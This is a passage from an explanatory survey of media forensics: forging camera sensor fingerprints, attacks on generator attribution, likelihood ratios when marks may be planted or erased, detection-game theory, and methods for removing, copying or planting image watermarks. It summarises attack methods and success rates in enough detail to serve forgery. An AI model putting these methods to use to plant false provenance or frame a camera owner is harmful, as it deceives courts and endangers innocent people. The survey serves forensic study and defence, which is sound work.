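Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González, in *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, suggest a way to detect a planted fingerprint without the stolen photos. They estimated the fingerprint of a Nikon D3200 from 25 photos and could see traces of four of them in it, even with a more advanced denoising filter. In a more extreme case, they combined 24 dark photos with one that contained text, and the text remained legible in the fingerprint. A planted fingerprint may therefore carry shapes that don't belong in the forged picture, and an examiner could look for them. The paper presents this as a possibility rather than a finished test. It would probably work best when Eve has few photos, which is also when the triangle test is strongest.

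The same residue is a privacy risk. Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González imagine a police force that sends only a camera's fingerprint abroad to avoid sharing pictures of abused children, but the fingerprint still contains information that could identify the children. They also designed a test for whether a particular photo was used to estimate a fingerprint. A convicted criminal might use this test to work out which informant had supplied the pictures.

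### Copying with less residue

Li and colleagues designed their attack to defeat the triangle test. They divided the target picture into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and estimated the fingerprint for each block from 10 stolen photos chosen at random. If Eve has 100 photos, each photo leaves its residue in only about a tenth of the blocks.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,900 images from four cameras. Alice owned a Nikon D7000, and Eve used another Nikon D7000, a Canon and a Pentax. The next table covers the forgeries from Eve's Nikon. These were the hardest to detect when they used the dispersed method on large collections and compared forgeries with each other. The decibel values are the PSNR between the picture before and after planting, so 55 dB means a weaker fingerprint than 50 dB. The other figures are the percentage of stolen photos that the triangle test detected at a false alarm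 rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Photos Eve copied from | Ordinary copy, 50 dB | Dispersed copy, 50 dB | Dispersed copy, 55 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 92.1% | 54.2% | 12.0% |
| 200 | 80.1% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 67.5% | 7.3% | 0.9% |

At 50 dB, the dispersed forgeries still fooled camera identification in 98 to 100 percent of cases across the three cameras. At 55 dB, the rate was 93 to 94 percent for Eve's Nikon and 77 to 82 percent for the other two, so Eve got fewer matches when she hid from the triangle test.

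Dispersal may not fully explain the lower detection rates. A fingerprint estimated from 10 photos is noisier than one estimated from 100, so at the same PSNR it contains less of Alice's true fingerprint, and each stolen photo's residue is weaker too. Planting an ordinary copy more weakly has a similar effect. With 100 stolen photos, raising the PSNR from 50 to 55 dB lowered detection from 92.1 to 63.8 percent, while every forgery from Eve's Nikon still matched. Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal picture quality, so their results don't separate the benefit of dispersal from that of weaker planting.

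Alice can still pool her evidence. With 300 stolen photos and a detection rate of 7.3 percent, she would find about 22 of them, well above the two or so false alarms expected in a collection of 2,000. At 0.9 percent she would find about three, which is weak evidence. Li and colleagues tested pooling with 60 photos at a time. The average detection rate for dispersed copies was below 53.4 percent when Eve had stolen at least 200 photos and these made up at most 40 percent of those Alice checked. Even when every photo Alice checked was stolen, the rate stayed below 88.3 percent, compared with more than 95.9 percent for ordinary copies.

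Comparing forgeries with each other worked better. With 300 stolen photos, it detected 25 percent of the dispersed forgeries from Eve's Nikon, 48 percent from the Canon and 68 percent from the Pentax, all at 50 dB. Li and colleagues suspect that the Nikon forgeries were hardest to detect because Eve's Nikon shares its hardware and software with Alice's, so its pictures had less unusual noise in common. Using the victim's model of camera also helps a careful forger avoid mismatched compression settings.

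Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck's *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* cites a 2014 attack on the triangle test by Marra and colleagues as one of several that reportedly make detection less likely. A positive result still helps Alice, because an authentic picture should rarely produce one, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the picture is genuine if Eve may have had hundreds of photos.

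### Holding part of the fingerprint back

Alice can keep part of her fingerprint secret by publishing only JPEGs and keeping her uncompressed photos private. The fingerprint is spread almost evenly over coarse and fine detail, and JPEG compression discards mainly the finest detail, so Eve can estimate only the part that survives compression. Quiring and colleagues call the part that compression removes the fragile fingerprint.

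To test for it, an examiner keeps only the DCT coefficients for finer detail. In an experiment on 1,442 uncompressed pictures from six cameras, just the 28 finest of the 64 coefficients in each block identified cameras as well as all 64 did. Keeping fewer makes the test harder to fool but eventually weakens identification. For photos published at JPEG quality 85, Quiring and colleagues recommend a setting that keeps 15.

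They gave Eve 4,648 JPEGs from one Nikon camera, far more than in the earlier experiments, and planted her estimate of its fingerprint in 100 uncompressed pictures from another camera. When the JPEGs had a quality of 100, which discards very little, she succeeded. At quality 85 and with the recommended setting, no planting strength gave her a convincing match. They also tried to reconstruct the discarded coefficients from neighbouring pixels, but could not reliably recover even the signs of the missing fine-detail values. The reconstructed photos gave Eve a worse estimate than before.

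Quiring and colleagues consider the defence secure when the published photos have a JPEG quality of 90 or lower. If Eve has compressed copies of the photos Alice used to make her own fingerprint, the limit falls to about 70, so Alice should make it from photos she has never shared. They also collected 1.4 million JPEGs from Twitter, Instagram, Flickr and two other sites. The average quality was 83.5, with a standard deviation of 9.2, so many pictures were probably above 90, and a site's usual settings don't guarantee that a particular owner is safe.

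The fragile fingerprint works well alongside the triangle test, because planting the estimate more strongly helps Eve defeat the fragile test but makes the triangle test more likely to detect the photos she used. In an experiment with 150 stolen JPEGs of quality 90 and the more lenient setting of 28 coefficients, Eve could defeat the fragile test only by planting her estimate so strongly that the triangle test detected more than half of the photos she had used.

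This defence works only for uncompressed pictures. Alice can reject a supposed raw file from her camera if it lacks the fragile part, but a genuine JPEG from her camera would lack it too. Eve can therefore still frame her with a JPEG, the format most people would expect a leaked photo to be in. Alice must also have kept her uncompressed photos private from the start, because uploading a large collection even once would give Eve the fragile part.

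### Planting a learned trace

The camera fingerprint is easy to copy because it has a simple formula. A noiseprint, which has no such formula, is a pattern that a neural network extracts from a picture. The network was trained on pairs of image patches to give similar outputs for patches from the same camera and sensor position, and different outputs for other pairs. If someone has pasted a boat into a photo, the noiseprint usually looks different around the boat.

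Elliethy (2023), in *Neural noiseprint transfer*, nevertheless planted noiseprints with the network that extracts them. One method starts with a blank image and adjusts its pixels until it looks like the forged picture but produces the noiseprint of an authentic one. A faster method trains a second network to do this in one step. Neither method needs a collection of the victim's photos. On DSO-1, a standard set of forgeries, the two methods reduced three measures of how well an examiner could locate the pasted regions by 64 to 77 percent.

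The advantage over cruder methods was small, since a plain median filter reduced the same measures by 60 to 71 percent. Noiseprint transfer also changed the pictures far more than planting a camera fingerprint does. Its PSNR was about 31.5 dB, which means roughly 70 times the squared error of a 50 dB forgery. Elliethy argues that examiners can easily detect median filtering, and that noiseprint transfer leaves no comparable statistical traces. But the early JPEG erasers also seemed to leave no traces until examiners designed tests for them, so this argument needs testing with a detector trained on the transferred pictures.

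### The traces of AI generators

AI-generated pictures can falsely match a camera even when no one has planted its fingerprint. Klier and Baier compared 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones, using the standard procedure and a PCE threshold of 60. Every ChatGPT picture matched every phone, and 61 percent of the Firefly comparisons gave a false match. Someone could therefore generate an image of child abuse and accuse a phone's owner of taking it, and an examiner who followed the standard procedure might confirm the accusation.

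An anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures caused the false matches. When Klier and Baier cropped each picture and fingerprint to the central 512 × 512 pixels, all the false matches disappeared. Their collection was small and the phones were old, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. An examiner can easily apply the same crop, but someone already implicated by an uncropped comparison may need to ask for it.

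Klier and Baier also estimated fingerprints for the two generators, using the same method as for a camera. Each fingerprint matched other pictures from the same generator with very high scores, but only at the same resolution. Unlike a camera's fingerprint, a generator's depends on the requested image size, and cropping a picture to another size does not give it that size's fingerprint.

Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, measured how well such traces resist attack. They tested 14 methods for identifying which generator made a picture, using 256 × 256 pixel faces from 12 generators. In a removal attack, they changed a picture until the method attributed it to any wrong generator. In a forgery attack, they tried to make the method attribute the picture to one wrong generator, chosen at random. They attacked only pictures that the method had attributed correctly, and kept the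 PSNR above 35 dB.

An attacker with full knowledge could use the method's calculations to decide how to change each pixel. An attacker with partial knowledge knew only which generators were candidates. This attacker trained a substitute classifier on those generators' pictures and attacked it, hoping the same attack would fool the real method. The table shows five of the 14 methods. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns give success rates.

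| Feature the method examines | Correct without attack | Removal, full knowledge | Removal, partial knowledge | Forgery, full knowledge | Forgery, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5 | 100 | 78.2 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Statistics of DCT coefficients | 94.9 | 100 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| Fall-off in fine detail | 79.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Noise residual | 66.7 | 100 | 9.6 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
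| Deviation from real images in pixel values | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 16.4 | 0 |

The most accurate methods were often easy to attack. The two methods in the bottom rows resisted attackers with partial knowledge much better, but they wrongly attributed about a third of unattacked pictures.

Yao and Juarez also tried everyday edits that require no knowledge of the method, such as light JPEG compression or shrinking a picture by a tenth and enlarging it again. The University of Edinburgh, where they work, reports that such edits succeeded just over 50 percent of the time, but results varied widely by method. For six of the 14 methods, the most effective edit removed the trace from more than half of the pictures, including 98.6 percent for the method based on the fall-off in fine detail. For the method based on how pixel values deviate from those of real images, no edit removed the trace from more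 than 1.2 percent.

### Is planting always harder?

Removal succeeded more often than forgery against all 14 methods, but the definitions account for part of the difference. Each method must choose one of 12 generators. A removal succeeds if the method picks any of the 11 wrong ones, while a forgery succeeds only if it picks the one the attacker intended, so every successful forgery also counts as a removal. Yao and Juarez note that with only two possible answers, such as "real" and "AI-made", removing one is the same as forging the other.

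Luck can also account for some of the successful forgeries. Yao and Juarez chose the targets at random, so an attacker who only removed the trace would hit the target by chance one time in 11. For the neural network in the table, chance alone would give a forgery rate of about 7 percent with partial knowledge, compared with 5.7 percent for the deliberate attack. Against the method based on the fall-off in fine detail, the attack achieved 25.5 percent, well above the 9 percent expected by chance.

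Full knowledge closed most of the gap for some methods. Forgery succeeded at least 97 percent of the time against four of the 14, so a company can't safely assume that its generator won't be falsely blamed for a harmful image once the attribution software is public. A real accuser would also choose a target instead of drawing one at random. Generators whose traces were harder to remove tended to be easier to frame, and diffusion models were generally in this group. The University of Edinburgh describes half of the generators as vulnerable to forgery.

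Planting a camera fingerprint may even be easier than erasing one. An examiner tests for each camera separately, so a picture can match two of them, and Eve can add Alice's fingerprint without removing the one already there. Whether planting or erasing is easier therefore depends on what the detector tests for as well as on the trace.

Alice has an advantage that a generator's owner may lack, because Eve copies her fingerprint from particular photos, and those photos leave residue in the forgery. The forgery attacks by Yao and Juarez instead adjust a picture until a classifier gives the desired output, so they may leave nothing that a company could match to its own images. Yao and Juarez leave open whether these attacks produce other traces that an examiner could detect.

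## How much does a detection prove when both attacks are possible?

If a planted signal leaves no trace of the attack, an examiner has to judge how likely planting was. Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a minister taking a bribe, the minister says it is AI-made, and a detector finds an AI mark in it. Either a generator made the picture and marked it, or a camera took the picture and the mark is accidental or planted. The weight of the finding is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of detecting a mark if the picture is AI-made divided by the probability of detecting one if it is authentic. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, recommends a calculated ratio as the main way to express the strength of evidence when enough data exist.

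### The weight of a positive

Four quantities determine the ratio.

- d is the probability that the detector finds an intact mark.
- f is the false positive rate.
- e is the share of AI-made items whose mark someone has erased.
- p is the share of authentic items on which someone has planted a mark that the detector accepts.

Among AI-made items, a share of 1 − e still have their mark, and the detector finds it with probability d. Among authentic items, a share p carry a planted mark, and the remaining 1 − p can set off the detector only by accident, with probability f. Therefore

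likelihood ratio ≈ (1 − e) · d / (p + (1 − p) · f)

The formula leaves out the rare AI-made items that have lost their mark but set off the detector by accident.

Let d be 0.99 and f one in a million. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark, uses this value of f for watermarks that carry a payload. Its test compares the n bits decoded from an item with the payload that the verifier expects, and declares a match if at least k of them agree. If unmarked content yields random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of an accidental match is

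P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The benchmark takes the smallest k that keeps P at or below one in a million. For a 32-bit payload, that would be 30 bits. For a 16-bit payload no threshold is strict enough, because even a complete match happens by accident about once in 65,000 tries.

Without any attack, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by one millionth, or 990,000. If people erase the mark from half of the AI-made items and plant one on 1 percent of the authentic items, the ratio falls to about 50. Planting causes nearly all of this drop, since planting alone would reduce the ratio to 99, while erasing alone would halve it to 495,000. The ratio can never exceed 1/p, where p is the fraction of authentic items with a planted mark, however low the false positive rate f is. Lowering f from one in a million to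 one in a billion would raise the ratio in this example only from 49.495 to 49.500. A similar limit applies to DNA evidence. Even if a coincidental match has a probability of one in a billion, the ratio is only about 10,000 if the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons.

To turn the ratio into a probability, the examiner's audience needs the odds before the test. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of firearms evidence, gives the standard rule, which is to multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after the test. If the other evidence about the minister's photograph is evenly balanced, the odds that it is AI-made go from 1:1 to about 50:1, a 98 percent probability. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1:99, they rise to about 1:2, a 33 percent probability, so the picture is still more likely to be authentic than AI-made despite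 the mark.

The table keeps d at 0.99, f at one in a million and e at one half.

| Authentic items with a planted mark (p) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI, from odds of 1:1 | Probability of AI, from odds of 1:99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495,000 | over 99.9% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,900 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 490 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 98% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 83% | 5% |
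| About 1 in 2 | 1 | 50% | 1% |

The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance warns experts against confusing a likelihood ratio with the odds that a conclusion is true, an error known as the transposed conditional or prosecutor's fallacy. A likelihood ratio of 50 means that a mark is 50 times more probable on an AI-made picture than on an authentic one. The picture is 50 times more likely to be AI-made than authentic only if the two were equally likely before the test.

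A mark is not evidence either way when (1 − e)d is about equal to p, because it is then equally common on fake and authentic pictures. If half of the marks are erased, someone would have to plant marks on nearly half of the authentic pictures to make the rates equal. If 95 percent of the people who make fakes erase the mark, planting it on only 5 percent of authentic pictures is enough. With any more erasing or planting, finding an AI mark would slightly favour authenticity.

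The absence of a mark is evidence that an item is authentic, but erasure weakens that evidence. When nobody attacks, only 1 percent of AI-made items lack a detectable mark, so its absence divides the odds that an item is AI-made by 100. If half of the marks are erased, 50.5 percent of AI-made items lack one, compared with about 99 percent of authentic items, so its absence only halves the odds. Using a generator that never adds a mark has the same effect as erasing one. If half of the AI-made items come from such generators and people erase half of the remaining marks, detecting a mark multiplies the odds by about 25, and finding none reduces them by only a quarter.

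### Attackers choose their targets

The value of p depends on which authentic items one counts. Suppose that newspapers publish ten million authentic photographs in a year and attackers plant AI marks on 100 of them. Among all the photographs, p is one in 100,000, and a positive has a ratio of about 45,000. But the attackers want to discredit particular photographs, so all 100 may be among the 2,000 authentic ones whose origin people dispute. Among those, p is 5 percent and the ratio is about 10. A court needs the second figure because it sees the disputed photographs.

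Accidental detections can become concentrated in the same way. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector wrongly flags about ten of the ten million photographs. If people start to dispute photographs because the detector flagged them, those ten also end up among the 2,000 disputed authentic photographs. The detector has then wrongly flagged half a percent of the 2,000, 5,000 times the laboratory rate. So even a correctly measured laboratory false positive rate doesn't limit the error rate among disputed photographs.

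Forensic scientists often value the likelihood ratio because, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* notes, it doesn't vary with prevalence. The ratio stays the same whether examiners see many or few pairs of cartridge cases fired by the same gun, as long as their error rates on same-gun and different-gun pairs don't change. An attacker breaks this condition by changing the error rate on the items that someone has a reason to dispute. A ratio measured on holiday photographs may therefore be far too high for photographs of police violence.

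The value of p is the share of disputed authentic items on which someone tries to plant a mark, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. Researchers can measure the success rate in a laboratory, and for several watermarks it may be close to 1, since *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* reports nearly perfect planting from a single leaked image. How often someone tries depends on motives and opportunities, which vary from case to case. An examiner can ask who had the file before the detector read it, whether any of those people wanted the picture discredited, and whether an earlier copy lacks the mark.

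Such answers rarely produce a reliable number. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, experts with enough relevant data report a ratio to one or two significant figures. Those with limited data give only its order of magnitude, and those who rely on experience alone describe it in words. Experts who combine these methods should report the result in the form that suits the least precise one. So an expert who knows f to several decimal places but has to judge p from experience should not tell a court that the ratio is 990,000, or even 49.5.

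### Ratios that leave planting out

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) derives a likelihood ratio of about 99 directly from a detector's laboratory rates of 99 percent true positives and 1 percent false positives, and proposes a minimum ratio of 10 for admitting such evidence in court. The paper's wider framework considers an insider who forges signed records with a stolen key, but the ratio of 99 does not account for planted marks. If someone plants marks on 9 percent of the disputed authentic items, the ratio falls to about 10 even when nobody erases anything. If people also erase half of the genuine marks, planting marks on only 4 percent of the authentic items lowers the ratio to the same level.

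Researchers who study camera fingerprints usually define the alternative explanation with the same effect. In *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods*, the prosecution's proposition is that a picture comes from camera C, and the defence's is that it doesn't. The test pictures for the defence's proposition are ordinary photographs from other cameras, so they measure how often a match occurs by chance. Alice, the camera owner whom Eve framed in the previous section, has the more specific defence that the picture comes from another camera and carries a copy of her fingerprint. Nearly all the forgeries that Li and colleagues made at 50 dB matched her camera. A match is therefore about equally probable whether Alice took the picture or Eve forged it, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1. Only further evidence, such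 as the triangle test, can distinguish them.

Even the accidental part of the formula can be hard to estimate. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three text watermarks against US federal courts' standards for scientific evidence, which include a known error rate. An open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text, not Google's production system, detected 6 of 30 untouched marked texts and wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human-written texts. These figures give a likelihood ratio of only 3.7, even without an attack. The samples were so small that the ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to about 12 at the extremes of the confidence intervals for the two rates.

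The other two watermarks produced no false positives among 237 texts, but this supports only an upper limit of 1.6 percent on the false positive rate. A laboratory would need to test about three million unmarked items without a false alarm to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Designers therefore calculate the rate instead, as the benchmark does with its binomial formula. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025), which presents a planting attack, uses the same kind of calculation for images without a watermark. The calculation is valid only if the decoded bits are random, and those from a planted mark are not, because the attacker has chosen them to match.

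Tamim and Khan also mention that a watermark can spread unintentionally, because a model trained on another model's marked output may reproduce traces of the mark. A positive could therefore come from the original model, a model that inherited its mark, or a forger. If the question is whether a particular company's model wrote a text, inherited marks belong in the denominator alongside planted ones.

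*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) treats accuracy on unmarked text and resistance to attack as separate requirements. It recommends that a detector report its score, its threshold, the kind of text used to calibrate it, the expected false positive rate and the known ways it fails. A reader who has this information can check f and d, but still has to estimate e and p.

### A game between examiner and attacker

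An examiner could limit p without guessing at anyone's motives if planting failed no matter how many people tried it. Mathematicians have studied when a detector can resist every attack of a given size. Barni and Tondi (2013) began with an attacker who acts on one side only in *The Source Identification Game*. They restated the game a year later in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*.

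Two sources, X and Y, each produce a long sequence of symbols, such as pixel values. X represents normal conditions and Y represents suspicious ones. The attacker alters a sequence from Y so that the examiner will attribute it to X, but must keep the average change per symbol below a fixed limit. The examiner must keep the probability of wrongly rejecting a sequence from X below 2^(−λn), where n is the length of the sequence and λ is a positive constant. Within these limits, the attacker tries to maximise the share of altered sequences that the examiner attributes to X, and the examiner tries to minimise it.

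To solve the game, Barni and Tondi assume that each symbol is independent of the others and that both players know how often each source produces each symbol. They also assume that the examiner uses only first-order statistics, which count the symbols and ignore their order. For long sequences, the examiner's best rule is then to accept a sequence as coming from X if its histogram is close enough to X's distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This rule is best whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best reply is to move the histogram as close to X's distribution as the limit allows.

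The outcome depends on the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which Barni and Tondi call the security margin. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. The examiner can make both kinds of error vanish exponentially fast as the sequences get longer if the attacker's limit is smaller than this distance, but not if it is equal or larger.

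Suppose that coin X lands heads 70 percent of the time and coin Y 50 percent. To make 1,000 tosses of Y look like tosses of X, an attacker has to turn about 200 tails into heads, so the security margin is 0.2 changes per toss. Random noise of the same size would not help the attacker, because reversing each result with a probability of 20 percent would turn about as many heads into tails as tails into heads, and Y would still show about 50 percent heads. This makes precise Böhme and Kirchner's distinction between robustness and security. An examiner can withstand noise of a given size and still be fooled by an attacker who makes equally large changes.

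Much depends on the assumption that examiners use only first-order statistics. When attackers first tried to erase traces of JPEG compression, examiners caught them by looking beyond the histogram. An attacker who exceeds the security margin has therefore beaten only examiners who rely on first-order statistics, and others may still find evidence of the attack.

Real examiners don't know the exact distributions and have to learn them from samples. This generally favours the attacker, but Barni and Tondi prove that the security margin stays the same if the training sample grows in proportion to the sequence under test. In *Adversarial source identification game with corrupted training*, they later studied an attacker who also corrupts the examiner's training sample. Whether the examiner can tell the sources apart then depends on the share of corrupted samples as well as on the allowed change.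 With a camera fingerprint, the attacker would do this by adding doctored photographs to the collection from which the examiner estimates it.

### An attacker on both sides

*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) models an attacker who can alter sequences from both sources, to cause false positives as well as false negatives. Its examples include removing one camera's fingerprint and planting another's, and removing or adding a watermark. Another example is intruders who disguise their traffic to evade a network monitor, or flood the network with synthetic traffic to put it out of service.

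The attacker now has two limits: Δ₀ for changes to ordinary sequences and Δ₁ for changes to suspicious ones. In one version of the game, the examiner caps the false positive probability under the worst possible attack and then minimises false negatives. In the other, the examiner minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. Both versions lead to the same boundary. If the measure of change is a true distance, the examiner cannot reliably separate the sources when

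earth mover's distance ≤ Δ₀ + Δ₁

Only the sum of the two fractions an attacker can change matters. In the two-coin example, an attacker who can alter only Y must change 20 percent of its tosses. An attacker who can alter both coins needs to change only 10 percent of each coin's tosses, because both then show 60 percent heads.

Squared error, which underlies the PSNR figures for erased and planted images, is not a true distance in this sense, so attacking both sides can help even more. Moving a value half as far causes only a quarter of the squared error. An attacker who may cause a squared error of Δ on each side can therefore close a gap of up to 4Δ in squared error.

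Guarding against planted signals makes the examiner miss more real ones. In the version with a cap on false positives, the best rule for long sequences is essentially to flag a sequence only if no ordinary-looking sequence lies within Δ₀ of it. An examiner applying this rule to a watermark would have to ignore every mark that an attacker could have planted with an allowed change. If an attacker can plant a convincing mark with invisible changes, the examiner can flag almost nothing.

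Tondi and colleagues group the possible alterations by how many symbols of each kind change into each other kind. Their main theorem is that, for long sequences, the attacker can do no better than to pick one of the allowed groups at random and then a random alteration from that group. This holds whatever rule the examiner uses. The attacker doesn't need to know either distribution or, if the two limits are equal, which source produced the sequence. The strategy works because the number of groups grows much more slowly than the error probabilities shrink, so a random choice selects the most damaging group often enough.

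"Often enough" is a loose standard for sequences of realistic length. For 1,000 coin tosses, the random attack could succeed about a million times less often than the best one and still meet it. The permitted gap is far larger for pictures with 256 brightness levels. The theorem also uses "indistinguishable" loosely, to mean that the two errors cannot both shrink exponentially, so an examiner may still do better than guessing on a particular photograph.

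The theorem also assumes that symbols are independent and that the examiner ignores their order. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, and a watermark detector with a secret key looks for a pattern in particular places. Rearranging the pixels would leave the histogram intact but destroy that pattern, so the proof doesn't cover such a detector. Tondi and colleagues expect their results to extend easily to higher-order statistics, and leave more realistic sources and more than two hypotheses for future work.

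Later theory gives the adversary other powers. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025), each hypothesis allows a set of distributions, and the adversary chooses one from that set for each new observation after seeing the earlier ones. For tests of fixed length, the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart determines how far the examiner can reduce one error without increasing the other. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a hardest pair plays a similar role when the detector can remember only a limited number of states. These results also describe the worst case, in which the adversary is always present, so they have no counterpart to the shares e and p.

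Watermarks face a separate limit on how much damage they can survive. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) considers schemes that encode a mark as a string of symbols and only report whether it is intact. If an attacker alters the symbols independently, no such scheme can reliably survive changes to more than half of the encoded bits, or to more than a share of 1 − 1/q when each symbol has q possible values. In the case of bits, this is because an attacker who replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss changes about half of them, and the new string contains no information about the old one.

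This theorem limits how well a mark can resist erasing, and a designer who approaches that limit can make false positives more common. A detector that requires 30 of 32 bits to match accepts about one unmarked picture in eight million. To recognise a mark after an attacker has changed a quarter of the bits, it must accept 24 matches, which raises the false positive rate to about one unmarked picture in 290. A longer payload can lower that rate again, but it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the whole payload.

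## Can an AI watermark be removed, or planted on an authentic photograph?

Attackers could copy a watermark, including the message it carried, long before AI companies began to use watermarks. In the 1990s, a photographer might hide a name in a picture to prove ownership later. Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues focused their early overview of attacks on copyright in still images, which they considered urgent for online commerce. In 1998 Craver and colleagues showed how a thief could undermine such proof of ownership without removing the owner's watermark, in what researchers call an ambiguity attack. The thief subtracts a new watermark from the published picture and presents the result as the original. The owner can find the owner's mark in this supposed original, but the thief can also find the thief's mark in the real one, so the marks don't settle who had the picture first.

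In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) copied a watermark from one picture to another. They filtered the marked picture to estimate the watermark, adapted the estimate to the target picture and added it there. They didn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking algorithm, and the attack worked on commercial schemes as well as others. The same attack can make an authentic photograph look AI-generated by copying an AI watermark onto it.

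### Two families of image watermark

A post-processing embedder changes the pixels of a finished picture, so it can mark a photograph as easily as an AI image. Researchers often measure how much of the mark remains by bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the detector reads correctly, where 50 percent is no better than chance.

An in-generation scheme for a diffusion model can write the mark into the initial latent, the starting noise that the model removes in small steps to produce a picture. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the frequencies of that noise. Its detector runs the steps backwards to estimate the noise, which is called inversion, and looks for the rings. Gaussian Shading instead encrypts a bit string and uses it to choose the noise values, which still follow a normal distribution. Researchers call both schemes semantic watermarks, because the starting noise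 affects which objects appear in the picture and where.

Autoregressive generators build a picture from tokens, codes that each stand for a piece of the image and come from a fixed vocabulary. To mark the picture, the embedder uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to declare a share γ of the vocabulary "green", then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The detector recovers the tokens and counts the green ones. In an unmarked picture of T tokens, the count follows a binomial distribution with

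mean = γT, standard deviation = √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With 576 tokens and γ at one half, an unwatermarked picture has 288 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 12. A count of 360 is six standard deviations above the average and would occur by chance in about one in a billion unwatermarked pictures. Many text watermarks use the same rule, with words or parts of words as tokens.

### Removing a mark

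Attackers usually remove a watermark by regeneration, which means adding noise to the marked picture and having a diffusion model clean it up. The model restores a plausible picture but not necessarily the faint pattern that carried the mark. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this on 100 pictures for each of four post-processing schemes. Regeneration lowered the bit accuracy to between 56 and 60 percent for three of them, but only to 86 percent for the fourth, CIN, whose marks are more visible and more redundant. The PSNR was 25.4 dB because the model also invented new details, which a forger who cares about small print or a face may not accept.

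Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, found that adding a second watermark often damages the first one more and the picture less. They first trained a classifier to recognise which of eight schemes had marked a picture. It was right for 87.8 percent of pictures from a collection not used in training, though it mistook about a third of unmarked pictures for marked ones. The attack then applied the same scheme again, with a new message and key. For Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, which can only mark pictures as they are generated, it instead applied ZoDiac, which can mark existing pictures.

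The table shows how many pictures the original detector still recognised at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers kept the regeneration attacks weak enough to do no more visual damage than their own attack, except that regenerating four times did more. Stronger regeneration might therefore remove more marks but reduce picture quality further.

| Original watermark | After a second watermark | Message bits still correct | Regenerated once | Regenerated four times |
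|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 51% | 8% | 3% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 52% | 26% | 11% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 59% | 98% | 90% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | no message | 96% | 93% |
| ZoDiac | 46% | no message | 98% | 86% |
| WAM | 86% | 71% | 35% | 27% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 75% | 100% | 98% |

The attack left 62 of the 500 Tree-Ring pictures unaltered because the classifier misclassified them as unmarked. A better classifier would have lowered the Tree-Ring figure. With RoSteALS, the detector still found a mark in nearly every picture, but three quarters of the bits is too few to recover the message, because error correction in such schemes typically needs more than 90 percent. An examiner could therefore say that the picture had carried a mark but could not identify whose mark it was.

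Adding a second watermark is more useful for falsely claiming ownership of an image than for passing off an AI image as a photograph. When the second watermark used a different scheme from the first, its detector read about 99 percent of its bits correctly. Bulychev and colleagues note that whoever marks the picture last can plausibly claim to have made it, which brings back the ambiguity that Craver described. But if the attacker reapplied the same scheme, a checker that accepts any message from that scheme may still label the picture AI-made. The attacker also needs a working embedder, which is easy to get for open-source schemes but not for a company's private one.

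### Planting with many marked pictures

If a company puts the same message in every picture, an attacker can collect its output and look for what the pictures have in common. The simplest method averages many marked pictures and subtracts an average of unmarked ones, which largely cancels out the scenes and leaves a fixed mark. The attacker then adds the difference to a new picture. This method works poorly when the embedder adapts the mark to each picture, or when the unmarked pictures differ too much from the marked ones.

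Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *WMCopier*, replaced the average with a diffusion model that learned to produce the mark by training on 5,000 marked pictures. They took an unmarked picture a short way back towards noise and let the model restore it. This was enough to add the mark, whereas going all the way to noise ruined the picture. A final adjustment brought the result closer to the original.

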